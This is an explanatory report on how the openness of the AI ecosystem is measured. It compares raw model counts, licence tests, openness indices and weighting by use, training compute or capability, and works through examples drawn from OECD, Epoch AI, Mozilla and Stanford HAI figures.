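# Measuring how open the AI ecosystem is: model counts, capability, use, computing power and lag

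## What an openness figure measures

The openness of AI is the extent to which people outside a developer can obtain a model and the materials behind it, and then use, study or change them. Governments, companies and researchers often measure the openness of the whole field with a number, such as the percentage of models that anyone can download or how many months downloadable models trail the best ones. Two such numbers can both be correct and still support opposite conclusions about how open the field is.

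Open models can appear to have won or to be behind, depending on the measure. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, contains figures that support each view. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests on to models from many companies, had open weights, meaning anyone could download and run them. On 1 September 2026, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a leading ranking of what models can do, were closed, meaning outsiders could use them only through a company's service.

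OpenRouter ranks models by the number of tokens they process, while the Intelligence Index ranks them by test results. A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads or writes. OpenRouter adds up the tokens in users' prompts and in the models' answers, counting only traffic through its own service. The total measures how much text a model handled, not how many people used it or how good its answers were. The Intelligence Index is a capability index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. A benchmark is a standardised test that researchers give to many models. Another capability index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, drew on 39 benchmarks when Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) described it in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

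A model can be heavily used without being at the frontier, which is the highest capability score that any model has reached by a given date. Many everyday requests do not need the best model, and a cheaper one will do. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of open weights whose signatories include Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, recommends that organisations keep frontier models for the hardest problems and run smaller, specialised ones everywhere else.

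### What downloading a model's weights allows

Leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections. A model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts these numbers to reduce the model's mistakes on a very large body of examples, and the finished weights hold what the model has learned. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, which is why it matters so much whether a developer publishes them.

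A person who has downloaded a model's weights can run it on their own or rented machines without sending data to its developer. They can examine it and test it for flaws. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples, so that it handles a neglected language better or writes medical notes. They can publish the altered copy, which is called a derivative model, as are compressed and repackaged versions.

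The same access lets people remove safeguards. Developers train models to refuse some harmful requests, and a modest amount of further training can undo that. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for abuse, close an account, or correct a fault for every user at once. A developer can do none of this with copies on other people's computers, and it cannot recall them. A hosting site can delete the files, which will stop casual users, but anyone who kept them or finds them elsewhere still has the model. People on different sides of the debate over open release accept this loss of control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes safety conditions on the release of advanced models because weights come with "no undo button", and the companies behind the Microsoft letter, who oppose a ban, concede that developers lose control of weights once they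 release them.

### From fully closed to fully open

A developer can release a model in several ways between keeping it entirely internal and making every ingredient public. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges releases in six levels of access. Bengio and colleagues use seven, which the table below follows, except that it cites Mozilla for its fully open example, a national model from a Swiss public consortium. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another.

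| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Google's Flamingo | Closed |
| Hosted | Use the model inside one application | Midjourney v7 | Closed |
| API | Send requests from their own software | Anthropic's Claude 4 | Closed |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model through the developer's service | OpenAI's GPT-5 | Closed |
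| Downloadable weights | Run and modify the model on their own computers | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 | Open-weight |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions on use | Also inspect how the developer made the model | BLOOM | Open-weight |
| Fully open | All of this, for any purpose | The Swiss national model | Open-weight and open-source |

Solaiman's scale has a level for staged release, in which a developer gives access to progressively larger groups of users, and it makes fewer distinctions among downloadable models. Both scales have an identifiable step at which the developer releases the weights, and the usual division between closed and open-weight models falls there. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through a service run by its developer or a partner, or cannot use at all. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whatever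 its licence and whether or not the developer discloses the training data. Open-source AI is a stricter category, because the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires freedom of use and information about training data and code. Most models that people call "open source" are open-weight but do not meet this definition.

The two-way split between open and closed models hides large differences within each group. Flamingo and GPT-5 both count as closed, though customers could fine-tune GPT-5 and nobody outside Google could use Flamingo. The digital ministers of the G7 (2026), a group of large advanced economies, divide downloadable models into four tiers according to the licence and the materials that come with the weights.

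Even a finer scale simplifies, because a developer can open some parts of a model and keep others closed. The G7 names five elements that together determine openness: the restrictions on use, the weights, the code for running the model, the code for training it, and the training data. *AI openness*, an article from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), points out that one developer may publish code and withhold the weights while another publishes weights with little documentation. No single ranking of those two releases suits everyone, because a programmer may learn more from the code, while a person who wants to run the model needs the weights.

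### From one model to an ecosystem

A single model's openness depends on what its developer has released, and anyone can check it. An ecosystem consists of all the models on offer and the people who build and use them. Its openness is a statistic, which can change even when no developer has changed anything. If customers move from a popular closed model to an open-weight one, the ecosystem becomes more open by any measure of use, although each model is as open as before.

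Some definitions of an ecosystem's openness reach beyond models. The OECD's *Benefits of AI openness*, a discussion paper for the G7, also takes in public access to datasets, documentation, safety tools and computing resources, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*. The common figures concern models alone, and those that state a percentage are cases of one formula:

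open share = Σ(wᵢ · oᵢ) / Σwᵢ

The symbol Σ means a sum over every model i in a chosen set. The term oᵢ records how open model i is. In the simplest version, it is 1 for an open-weight model and 0 for a closed one. The weighting factor wᵢ is how much model i counts, and is unrelated to the weights inside the model. The top of the fraction is therefore the amount that belongs to open models, and the bottom is the total.

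A raw count sets every wᵢ to 1, so the formula reduces to the number of open models divided by the number of all models. Both of the 2026 figures are raw counts over short lists. The open share is 8/10, or 80%, on OpenRouter's top ten and 0/4, or 0%, on the top four of the Intelligence Index. Choosing a short list is also a way of weighting, since it gives models on the list a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0.

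Analysts can instead make the factor proportional to a model's score, its use, or the computing power behind it. The usual measure of computing power is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second does about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ in a day, and ten thousand such chips running continuously for a hundred days would do about 8.6 × 10²⁵.

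Five invented models show how far the choice of factor can move the result.

| Model | Openness (oᵢ) | Factor in a raw count | Factor by use (trillions of tokens a month) | Factor by training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 15 | 50 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 25 | 8 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Open share | | 3/5 = 60% | 80/100 = 80% | 20/100 = 20% |

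All three percentages are correct. The 80% describes where the text goes, and the 20% describes where the training effort went. Units cancel when a percentage is calculated, so without a label, a share of tokens looks just like a share of models.

A raw count treats all models as equal, which is a strong assumption. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues looked at the ten most downloaded open-weight text models on Hugging Face, the main public library of such models. Some had about 400 times as many parameters as others. The researchers acknowledge that the number of parameters is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, but a difference this large is hard to reconcile with counting each model as one.

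The openness term can also take values between 0 and 1. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) places each model on a continuous scale, which it describes as a modelling abstraction, and Artificial Analysis (2025) publishes an Openness Index that scores models on their availability and on how much their developers disclose. Fractional scores keep differences that a yes-or-no answer loses, but they turn the result into an average degree of openness. Ten models that each score 0.5 give an open share of 50%, as do five fully open models and five fully closed ones. Depending on how the scale awards points, it might not be possible to download any of the ten half-open models.

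### Averages and maxima

An open share is a weighted average, so every model with a weight above zero affects it. The score gap and the lag depend only on the best models. The score gap is the difference in index points between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on one date. The lag is the time from when a closed model first reaches a capability level to when an open-weight model first does. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 today and a new open-weight model scores 140, the highest of any open-weight model. The score gap is 10 points. If a closed model first reached 140 five months ago, the lag at that level is five months.

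Measures that average over all models respond to different events than measures that compare only the best ones. In the example of five invented models, A is the most capable and C is the best open one. If developers release 95 more open-weight models, all weaker than C, the raw-count open share rises from 60% to 98%, but the score gap and the lag do not change. If one developer releases a single open-weight model that equals A, the score gap falls to zero, but the open share rises only from 60% to 67% (four of six models).

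Averages of quality can be distorted in the same way. The *AI openness* article tracks the average benchmark performance of open-weight models over time. According to a note on its chart, the average may drop when weaker models make up a larger share of the total. A reader could mistake such a drop for a decline in open models while the best of them were improving.

Maxima rest on one or two models, so a single release or flawed test can change them greatly. They also depend on which models the analyst includes. Developers reserve some models for internal use or a few chosen customers, and leaving those out can only shrink the score gap or leave it unchanged. Anyone who reports a gap or a lag should therefore say which closed models it covers.

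### Four policy questions and the measures that fit them

When officials ask how open AI is, they usually have a narrower concern in mind, such as competition, dependence on foreign suppliers, access for researchers, or misuse.

Competition depends on whether customers have real alternatives. The companies behind the Microsoft letter argue that open weights create rivalry among model developers and among the firms that sell chips, applications and services. Shares of use or revenue are a better test of that claim than a count of models, because models that nobody uses put no pressure on prices. But open-weight models' share of use could be high even in a concentrated market, if one company made all the popular ones, so a competition authority also needs each supplier's share.

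The formula cannot measure dependence on foreign suppliers, because oᵢ does not record where a model comes from. By Mozilla's tally, seven of the eight open-weight models in OpenRouter's top ten in August 2026 came from Chinese developers. A country that holds the weights can run the model at home, keep its data there, and continue using the model if the supplier cuts ties, but it has no guarantee of receiving the next version. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research institute, argues that Europe needs alternatives to Chinese open-weight models as well as to American closed ones. The right measure of dependence is share of use, broken down by the developer's country and separately by the country of the company that hosts the model, because a firm in one country often runs a model from another.

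The access researchers need depends on their work. Weights are enough to examine a model's internal workings or test how easily its safeguards can be removed, but tracing a behaviour back to its origin in training also requires the data and code. Giving every downloadable model a score of 1 hides this difference. Market share matters little to researchers, since they can study a model that has few other users. A more useful figure for them is the capability of the best model at each level of access, from API to fully open.

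For misuse, the main concern is proliferation, the risk that a dangerous capability reaches actors whom no developer can monitor or cut off. Such an actor needs only one sufficiently capable model, so the best downloadable model matters most, preferably as measured on the dangerous skill itself, and the average across all models is nearly irrelevant. Bengio and colleagues describe assessing a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. They caution that marginal risk is difficult to estimate in practice and that small increases can add up over successive releases. The lag between closed and downloadable models bears directly on marginal risk, because until a downloadable model catches up, a new capability is available only behind a company's safeguards, and defenders can use that time to prepare for when it is available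 without them.

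## Counting models: which to include and which to call open

A raw count weights every model equally, so the result depends on which models are included. An analyst first has to choose a population of models, decide what counts as one model, and set a test for openness. Each of these choices can change the share of models counted as open by tens of percentage points.

### Choosing the population

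The largest population is everything on Hugging Face, which has more than two million models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026). The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is a nonprofit that maintains the definitions of open-source software and open-source AI. Nearly all the models on Hugging Face are open-weight, because people use the site to publish files for others to download. The exceptions are mostly gated models, whose owners limit downloads to certain users. Closed models such as GPT-5 aren't counted because their weights aren't on the site. The open share of Hugging Face is therefore close to 100%, and it would stay there even if every leading developer stopped releasing weights.

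The site also grows much faster than developers can train new models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, shows that users uploaded about 332,000 models in the last quarter of 2025, up from 53,000 in the first quarter of 2023. A minimum standard can remove most of a list like this. According to the same report, GitHub, the main site for sharing code, had about 5.6 million AI projects in 2025. Users give stars to projects that interest them, and counting only projects with ten or more stars removes 96% of the total, leaving 206,880.

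Epoch AI keeps a far shorter list of "notable" models, which its researchers pick by hand on criteria such as advancing the state of the art, historical significance or a high number of citations. Stanford HAI's breakdown covers 95 notable models from 2025. Developers offered 45 of them through an API. The other 50 include models with open weights and no restrictions on use, which was the next most common arrangement, as well as some with restricted weights and some available only as a hosted service. The open share of notable models was therefore below 50/95, or 53%.

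Hand-picking keeps out unimportant models, but it makes the count depend on the pickers' judgement. A small open-weight model that thousands of companies run every day might be left out because it has few citations and breaks no records. Epoch AI also keeps adding older models to its database, so the total for a past year can change from one edition of the Stanford report to the next.

The OECD counts models that customers can pay to use. Its full paper for policymakers, also called *AI openness*, put open-weight models at about 55% of commercially available foundation models, which can be adapted to many tasks, in April 2025. The figure comes from AIKoD (AI Knowledge on Demand), an experimental database compiled from cloud companies' websites. In May 2025 it contained models from developers in 14 countries, offered by 51 cloud companies in 11 countries. The database includes a model only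 if at least one company sells it through an API. This rule excludes models that developers keep to themselves and the many downloadable models that nobody hosts commercially. The OECD cautions that the database may under-represent some cloud companies because of access restrictions in countries such as China and the speed at which new companies appear. Text models made up 78% of the offerings and image generators 18%, so the 55% covers more than chatbots.

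The 55% figure is no longer current. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of active text models rose from 22 in January 2024 to 453 in April 2026. The newer count does not separate open-weight models from closed ones, so it can't be used to update that figure.

The OECD's 55% describes a stock, because it covers every model on sale in April 2025 regardless of release date, while the 53% ceiling for notable models describes a flow, because Epoch AI's 95 models all came out in 2025. A closed model usually leaves the market when its developer withdraws it, but an open-weight model stays on sale as long as one cloud company still offers it. The stock could therefore become more open over time even if developers released the same mix of models every year.

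### Deciding what counts as one model

The word "model" can mean a family such as Llama, one version of it, one size of that version, or one setting at which a company runs it. The OECD's *AIKoD data*, a note on method, defines a model as a unique combination of six characteristics: the name of the base model, the variant, the version, the date of the latest update, the number of parameters, and the size of the context window, which is the most text a model can process at once. The OECD therefore counts four models when a developer publishes one design in four sizes, and also when a developer updates a single model three times and keeps all the dated versions on sale.

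Fine distinctions like these make a market look more varied than it is. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of text models in the OECD's newer count grew about 21-fold, while the number of developers grew about fivefold, from 9 to 47. Much of the growth came from the rise in the average number of listed models per developer, from 2.4 to 9.6.

Listing one model at several settings inflates the count of closed models. Many models have adjustable reasoning settings, which control how much work a model does on a problem before it answers, and some rankings list each setting separately. Stanford HAI's chart of the 15 models from 2025 that used the most energy on a medium-length request lists GPT-5 three times, at high, medium and low settings, and GPT-5 mini twice. Three entries are open-weight: DeepSeek V3.2, an experimental release of the same model, and Kimi K2 Thinking from the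 Chinese company Moonshot AI. A ranking by energy is not a fair sample of the market, but it shows how counting settings instead of models affects the open share.

| What counts as one model | Entries | Open-weight entries | Open share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each line of the chart | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| Each model, with its settings merged | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| The same, with the two DeepSeek releases also merged | 11 | 2 | 18% |
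| Each developer on the chart | 5 | 2 | 40% |

Merging the settings raises the open share, and merging the DeepSeek releases then lowers it. An analyst who merged entries for only the open models or only the closed ones could lower or raise the share without making a factual error.

Derivative models inflate the open count much more. *Open Source AI Discovery*, a study by Gabriel Toscano of Duke University in collaboration with the OSI, covers 20,069 Hugging Face models with the word "open" in their names or descriptive data. The vast majority build on larger models, most often Alibaba's Qwen family. In the example of five invented models, the 95 additions that raised the open share from 60% to 98% could all be fine-tuned or compressed copies of model C, made without training a new model from scratch. Customers' fine-tuned versions of closed models stay on the developer's servers and do not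 appear on public lists.

Even a single company's official repositories can far outnumber its distinct models. Toscano's data include 362 models from Alibaba's Qwen account on Hugging Face, while Stanford HAI counts 25 notable Alibaba models from 2014 to 2025 in Epoch AI's list.

The OECD excludes derivatives fine-tuned by anyone but the original developer, which is one reason its totals are much smaller than Hugging Face's. The European Open Source AI Index, a public comparison of how open different models are, gives many derivatives their own entries but names the base model beside each. For example, it lists Alpaca, Starling, LongAlign and UltraLM, which come from four different groups, as all based on versions of Meta's Llama. This approach is better if the count is meant to show activity as well as supply, because some derivatives are useful in their own right.

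Models can also be counted more than once when several companies host them. The OECD's method can count models by developer, by host, or by both. Counting every cloud company's offers separately raises the share of open-weight models, because many companies can host the same one without making a deal with its developer. A closed model is usually sold only by its developer and a few chosen partners. The OECD avoided this duplication in its 55% figure by counting unique models.

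### Testing for openness

The simplest test is whether people can download the weights. The OECD treats a model as open-weight if its developer labels it that way or if it is available on Hugging Face or Ollama, a service for running models on one's own computer. It also counts models sold by a cloud company other than the developer when there is no sign of a partnership between the two. Experts check doubtful cases by hand. Without that check, the rule would wrongly count Anthropic's closed models, which Amazon and Google sell under special agreements.

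In its note on method, the OECD describes the database as recording whether a developer released the weights under a permissive licence that allows commercial use. A model that people can download but may use only for research would fail this test, although it would pass the one in the policy paper.

The count of open models depends heavily on how the analyst treats licences. In Toscano's sample of 20,069 models, 4,697 had the Apache 2.0 licence and 1,086 had the MIT licence, two standard open-source licences that permit almost any use. No licence was known for 58% of the sample. If the analyst treats a missing licence as a restriction, 29% of the sample is open. Leaving those models out raises the share to about 69%, because 5,783 of the roughly 8,400 models with a known licence use Apache 2.0 or MIT. Treating a missing licence as permission raises it to 87%. If a model counts as open whenever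 its weights can be downloaded, almost all of the sample is open. The sample is not representative, since a model could enter it through its name alone, but any count by licence has the same problem with missing information.

Many well-known developers write their own licences, and Toscano quotes several of them. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3 came out must ask Meta for a separate licence. Meta also does not license Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people or companies based in the European Union. Alibaba's licence for some Qwen models has a similar threshold of 100 million users. DeepSeek's licence prohibits military use, and xAI forbids people to use Grok 2 or its outputs to train other AI models. All these models are open-weight, but none of their licences grants the complete freedom that "open source" normally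 implies.

A licence's name can also mislead. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Moonshot AI releases a Kimi model under a "modified MIT" licence, which adds a clause to the standard text. A program that sorts models by looking for "MIT" could count it as unrestricted.

Counting licences also tends to make developers look more open than their best models are. Toscano found that companies generally put their largest flagship models under restrictive custom licences and their smaller or older models under standard ones. Of the 362 models from the Qwen account, 236 (65%) had the Apache licence, but that share is a poor guide to the terms on Alibaba's best model at any given time. Meta was more consistent, as none of its 70 models had an Apache or MIT licence.

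#### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under the definition, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make this practical, the developer must supply the model's parameters, the complete code for training and running it, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

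The definition does not require developers to publish all their training data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides data into four classes by legal status. Developers must share data they are free to pass on, and say exactly where to find public data and data that others can obtain, even for a fee. They must describe in detail any data they cannot share, such as medical records, so that a hospital could build a matching dataset from its own patients.

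Critics argue that a system is not open unless outsiders can inspect all its training data, since otherwise nobody can fully reproduce it or check it for problems. The OSI replies that such a rule would confine open-source AI to fields where all data is free to share, which would exclude medicine. Both sides have a point, but the critics' rule would make the number of qualifying models even smaller. The OSI's rule is harder to apply because it depends on judging whether a description of the data is detailed enough. The OSI does not certify models, so there is no official list.

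Volunteers tested the definition on a range of models while the OSI was developing it. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licence terms. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible terms, or both. All twelve have downloadable weights, so 100% of this group is open-weight, while 42% (5/12) is open source.

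The difference is even greater among prominent recent releases. In its 2026 report, Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, all with downloadable weights, and found that none met the OSI's definition because none supplied the training-data information it requires. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, so it had no obvious reason to understate how many qualified. But the result depends on which releases Mozilla chose, because some developers, including the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models, do publish their data.

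Mozilla could lead readers to apply the wrong test by printing ten criteria from the OSI's older software definition next to the table. Those criteria do not mention training data. Half of the ten most used models in the first edition of Mozilla's report had OSI-approved licences, but the OSI notes that this does not mean they meet its definition for AI.

#### Scoring instead of sorting

Some organisations grade openness instead of using a single cutoff between open and closed. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, described in an OECD paper, lists 17 components of a complete release and sorts models into three classes. The lowest class requires the model's architecture, parameters and basic documentation under open licences. The middle class adds the code for training, testing and running the model, along with key datasets. The highest also requires the raw training data, a full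 research paper and copies of the model saved during training. An analyst can use the framework to report how many models fall into each class.

The Artificial Analysis Openness Index scores each model from 0 to 100 on availability and transparency. Availability covers access to the weights and the terms of their licence. Transparency covers the training data and the methods, each with separate marks for what the developer has disclosed and for the terms of reuse. Each of these six components is worth up to 3 points. For the two data components, Artificial Analysis averages the marks for pre-training, the main phase of training on huge amounts of text, and post-training, the later phase that shapes how the model behaves. It then adds up the points, out of 18, and converts the total to a scale of 100.

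The marks below are for two of the most open models that Artificial Analysis assessed when it launched the index in December 2025.

| Component | Requirement for 3 points | OLMo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | Nemotron Nano 9B v2 (NVIDIA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: access | Anyone can download them | 3 | 3 |
| Weights: licence | No meaningful limits | 3 | 2 |
| Data: access | Developer shares all of it | 3 | 2 |
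| Data: licence | No meaningful limits | 1 | 1 |
| Methods: disclosure | All key technical details | 3 | 3 |
| Methods: code | Full training code, open to commercial use | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 18 points | 16 | 12 |
| Score | 100 | 89 | 67 |

No model in the launch assessment scored 100, and Artificial Analysis found that developers released data and methods much less often than weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, a prominent example, had downloadable weights and a permissive licence but came with little other information.

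A model's total score is a poor guide to whether anyone can download it. Transparency accounts for 12 of the 18 points, and a closed model with a full API earns 2 of the 3 points for access to its weights. If its developer published all its training data, methods and code on unrestricted terms, the model would receive 14 points and score 78, more than Nemotron. An open-weight model with an unrestricted licence and no other disclosure would receive 6 points and score 33. No developer has disclosed that much about a closed model, but because one could, no cut-off score will reliably separate downloadable models from the rest. The mark for access to weights does separate them, because only downloadable models receive 3.

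### What a raw count is good for

Raw counts work well for tracking developers' habits, provided that the population, unit and test stay the same. In 2020, according to Stanford HAI, about as many notable models had open-source training code as had private training code. By 2023 most developers kept the code private, and in 2025 they did so for 80 of the 95 notable models and released open-source code for only 4. Over the same period, API-only releases became steadily more common. A simple count is enough to show both trends because neither depends on how good or popular the models were.

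Counting developers rather than models can also show how many suppliers a market has. Of the 95 notable models in Epoch AI's list for 2025, the United States accounts for 50, China for 30 and South Korea for 5. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together produced 42, or 44%. Because a few companies produce so many of the models, a change of policy at one of them can noticeably alter the open share. If a company with eleven open-weight models on the list had kept them all closed, the open share would have been almost 12 percentage points lower.

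A model count does not show which models people use. On Hugging Face, about 200 of roughly two million models, or 0.01%, account for nearly half of all downloads. A raw count of the site therefore consists almost entirely of models that each have a very small share of downloads.

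## Weighting models by capability

In a raw count, a compressed copy of an old model counts as much as the strongest model on the market. Of the 96 models that the analyst firm RedMonk tracks, 51% are open in some form, according to its *How to Think About Open Weight Models*. Yet Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models at the time, ranked only tenth on the Vals Index, a test of practical agent work. Weighting models by capability should fix this. It requires a capability score for each model and a rule for converting that score into a weighting factor.

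### Fitting one scale to many benchmarks

No single benchmark can score every model. Early models get almost nothing right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and recent ones get almost everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. Developers also rarely go back and run old models on new tests. The ECI, Epoch AI's capability index, gets around this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark along with the capability of each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published the method, which rests on one equation:

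expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how quickly scores rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The expected score is 88% when α_b × (C_m − D_b) is 2, and 12% when it is −2.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that share none. If models P and Q took an easy benchmark, and Q and R took a hard one, Q's two results give an estimate of how much harder the second benchmark is, which places P and R on one scale. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, then used standard least squares to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched the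 scores. Epoch AI has since extended the index to 41 benchmarks. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 mini scores 78% on a mock version of a well-known school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. One capability value for the model and a difficulty value for each benchmark can account for both results.

The equation contains only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding the same constant to every C and every D changes no prediction, and neither does multiplying them all by a constant and dividing the slopes by it. The data therefore don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, and researchers have to choose both. Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

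Ratios of capability scores aren't meaningful because they change with the scale. The first GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the paper's scale, a difference of 66%. On the public scale, they score 125.96 and 150, a difference of 19%. Differences in points are more useful, because the scale is linear and a 10-point step should in theory represent the same improvement anywhere on it. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine its intervals. That objection is right, but it matters less for models within a few points of each other than for comparisons across several years.

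Stanford HAI put the lead of the top closed model over the top open-weight model at 3.3% in March 2026. The figure appears to come from dividing two ratings on Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. The top rating was 1,503, so a 3.3% lead would be about 48 points. The percentage depends on where the scale starts, and Arena's ratings follow the Elo system from chess, which has an arbitrary zero point. Adding 1,000 to every rating would cut the lead to 2%, even though the votes were the same. A 48-point lead means that people would prefer the closed model's answer about 57% of the time.

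### Ten models, five weighting factors

The ten models below come from the data behind Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models up to 28 May 2026. They illustrate the arithmetic and are not a representative sample. The factor in the fourth column is the score itself. The factor in the fifth is 1 at a score of 150 and doubles with every 4 additional points.

| Model | Open-weight | Count | ECI score | Doubling every 4 points | Points above 150 | At least 155 |
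|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | No | 1 | 159.35 | 5.05 | 9.35 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 1 | 158.22 | 4.16 | 8.22 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 1 | 156.63 | 3.15 | 6.63 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 1 | 156.18 | 2.92 | 6.18 | 1 |
| Muse Spark | No | 1 | 155.11 | 2.42 | 5.11 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 1 | 152.58 | 1.56 | 2.58 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Yes | 1 | 151.60 | 1.32 | 1.60 | 0 |
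| Kimi K2.5 | Yes | 1 | 148.22 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5 | Yes | 1 | 146.62 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 1 | 146.46 | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum for open models | | 4 | 592.90 | 3.15 | 1.60 | 0 |
| Sum for all models | | 10 | 1,530.97 | 22.42 | 39.67 | 5 |
| Open share | | 40% | 38.7% | 14.1% | 4.0% | 0% |

Weighting the ten models by raw score gives nearly the same open share as a plain count, because the strongest model's score is only 9% higher than the weakest's. The size of that gap depends on where the scale's zero is set, which is arbitrary. Subtracting the same number from every score leaves the fit exactly as good but changes the open share. Subtracting 100 gives 36.3%, subtracting 140 gives 25.1%, and subtracting 146 gives 12.5%.

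The doubling rule avoids this problem. A model's factor is 2^((score − 150)/4), so GPT-5.5 Pro, 9.35 points above 150, has a factor of 2^2.34, or 5.05. Replacing 150 with any other reference point would multiply all ten factors by the same number, which cancels when the share is calculated. The open share does depend on the rate of doubling. It is 27.5% if the factor doubles every 10 points and 4.0% if it doubles every 2 points.

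Counting only the points above 150 measures the open-weight share of progress beyond GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Kimi K2.6 is the only open-weight model above 150, so the share is 1.60/39.67, or about 4%. None of the five models that score at least 155 is open-weight.

Every column uses the same benchmark results, and those results can't show which transformation is right. The choice depends on how much someone thinks extra capability is worth. Someone who thinks a model at 159 is worth about as much as one at 147 should use something near the raw count, and someone who cares only about tasks that models below 155 cannot do should use the last column.

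The choice of weighting also determines how much weak models can inflate the open share. If developers published 100 more open-weight models as capable as Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which scores 130.61, the open share would rise to 94.5% by count and 93.6% by raw score, but only to 25.6% under the doubling rule. The last two columns would not change.

### Thresholds, top-k lists and market values

A threshold is the easiest option to defend when a particular level of capability matters for a reason that can be stated in advance. RedMonk argues that the useful question about open-weight models is when they become "good enough". Its standard is Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and which made AI much more useful for practical work. RedMonk gives two possible dates for when open models reached that level, and the earlier is April 2026. Epoch AI's scores fit the April date.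 Opus 4.5 scores 149.89, and the open model Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April, scores 151.60. With Opus 4.5's score as the threshold, seven of the ten models qualify, and one of those seven is open, or 14%.

The drawback of a threshold is that a tiny difference in score can decide whether a model counts. In the example, the open share is one in seven with the threshold at 151 and zero with it at 152. An analyst with no independent reason to prefer one threshold should report the share at several.

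A top-k list counts only the k highest-scoring models. It needs no judgement about the size of gaps, and it keeps pace with the frontier, while a fixed threshold becomes easier to pass every year. But k is as arbitrary as a threshold. Among the ten models, the open share is 0% of the top six, 25% of the top eight and 40% of all ten. Ranks also don't measure the gaps between scores. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology news site's weekly summary of the Arena rankings, placed Kimi K3 22nd overall for 16–22 November 2026, the highest of any Chinese model. A top-20 list would leave it out, although it was 39 points behind the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a difference that corresponds to losing about 56% of votes.

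The remaining approach is to take the value of extra capability from outside the benchmarks, for example from the length of the tasks that a model can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with estimated capability (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit). When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. A factor proportional to task length would therefore double every 5 points, giving the ten models an open share of 17.8%.

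Weighting models by the length of task they can handle is easy to interpret, since a model that can do an eight-hour task counts twice as much as one that can do a four-hour task. Its weakness is that it assumes value grows in proportion to task length. A firm that needs only short translations gains little from a model that can work unaided all day. The 5-point rule describes models available when the index launched, so it may not hold for later ones.

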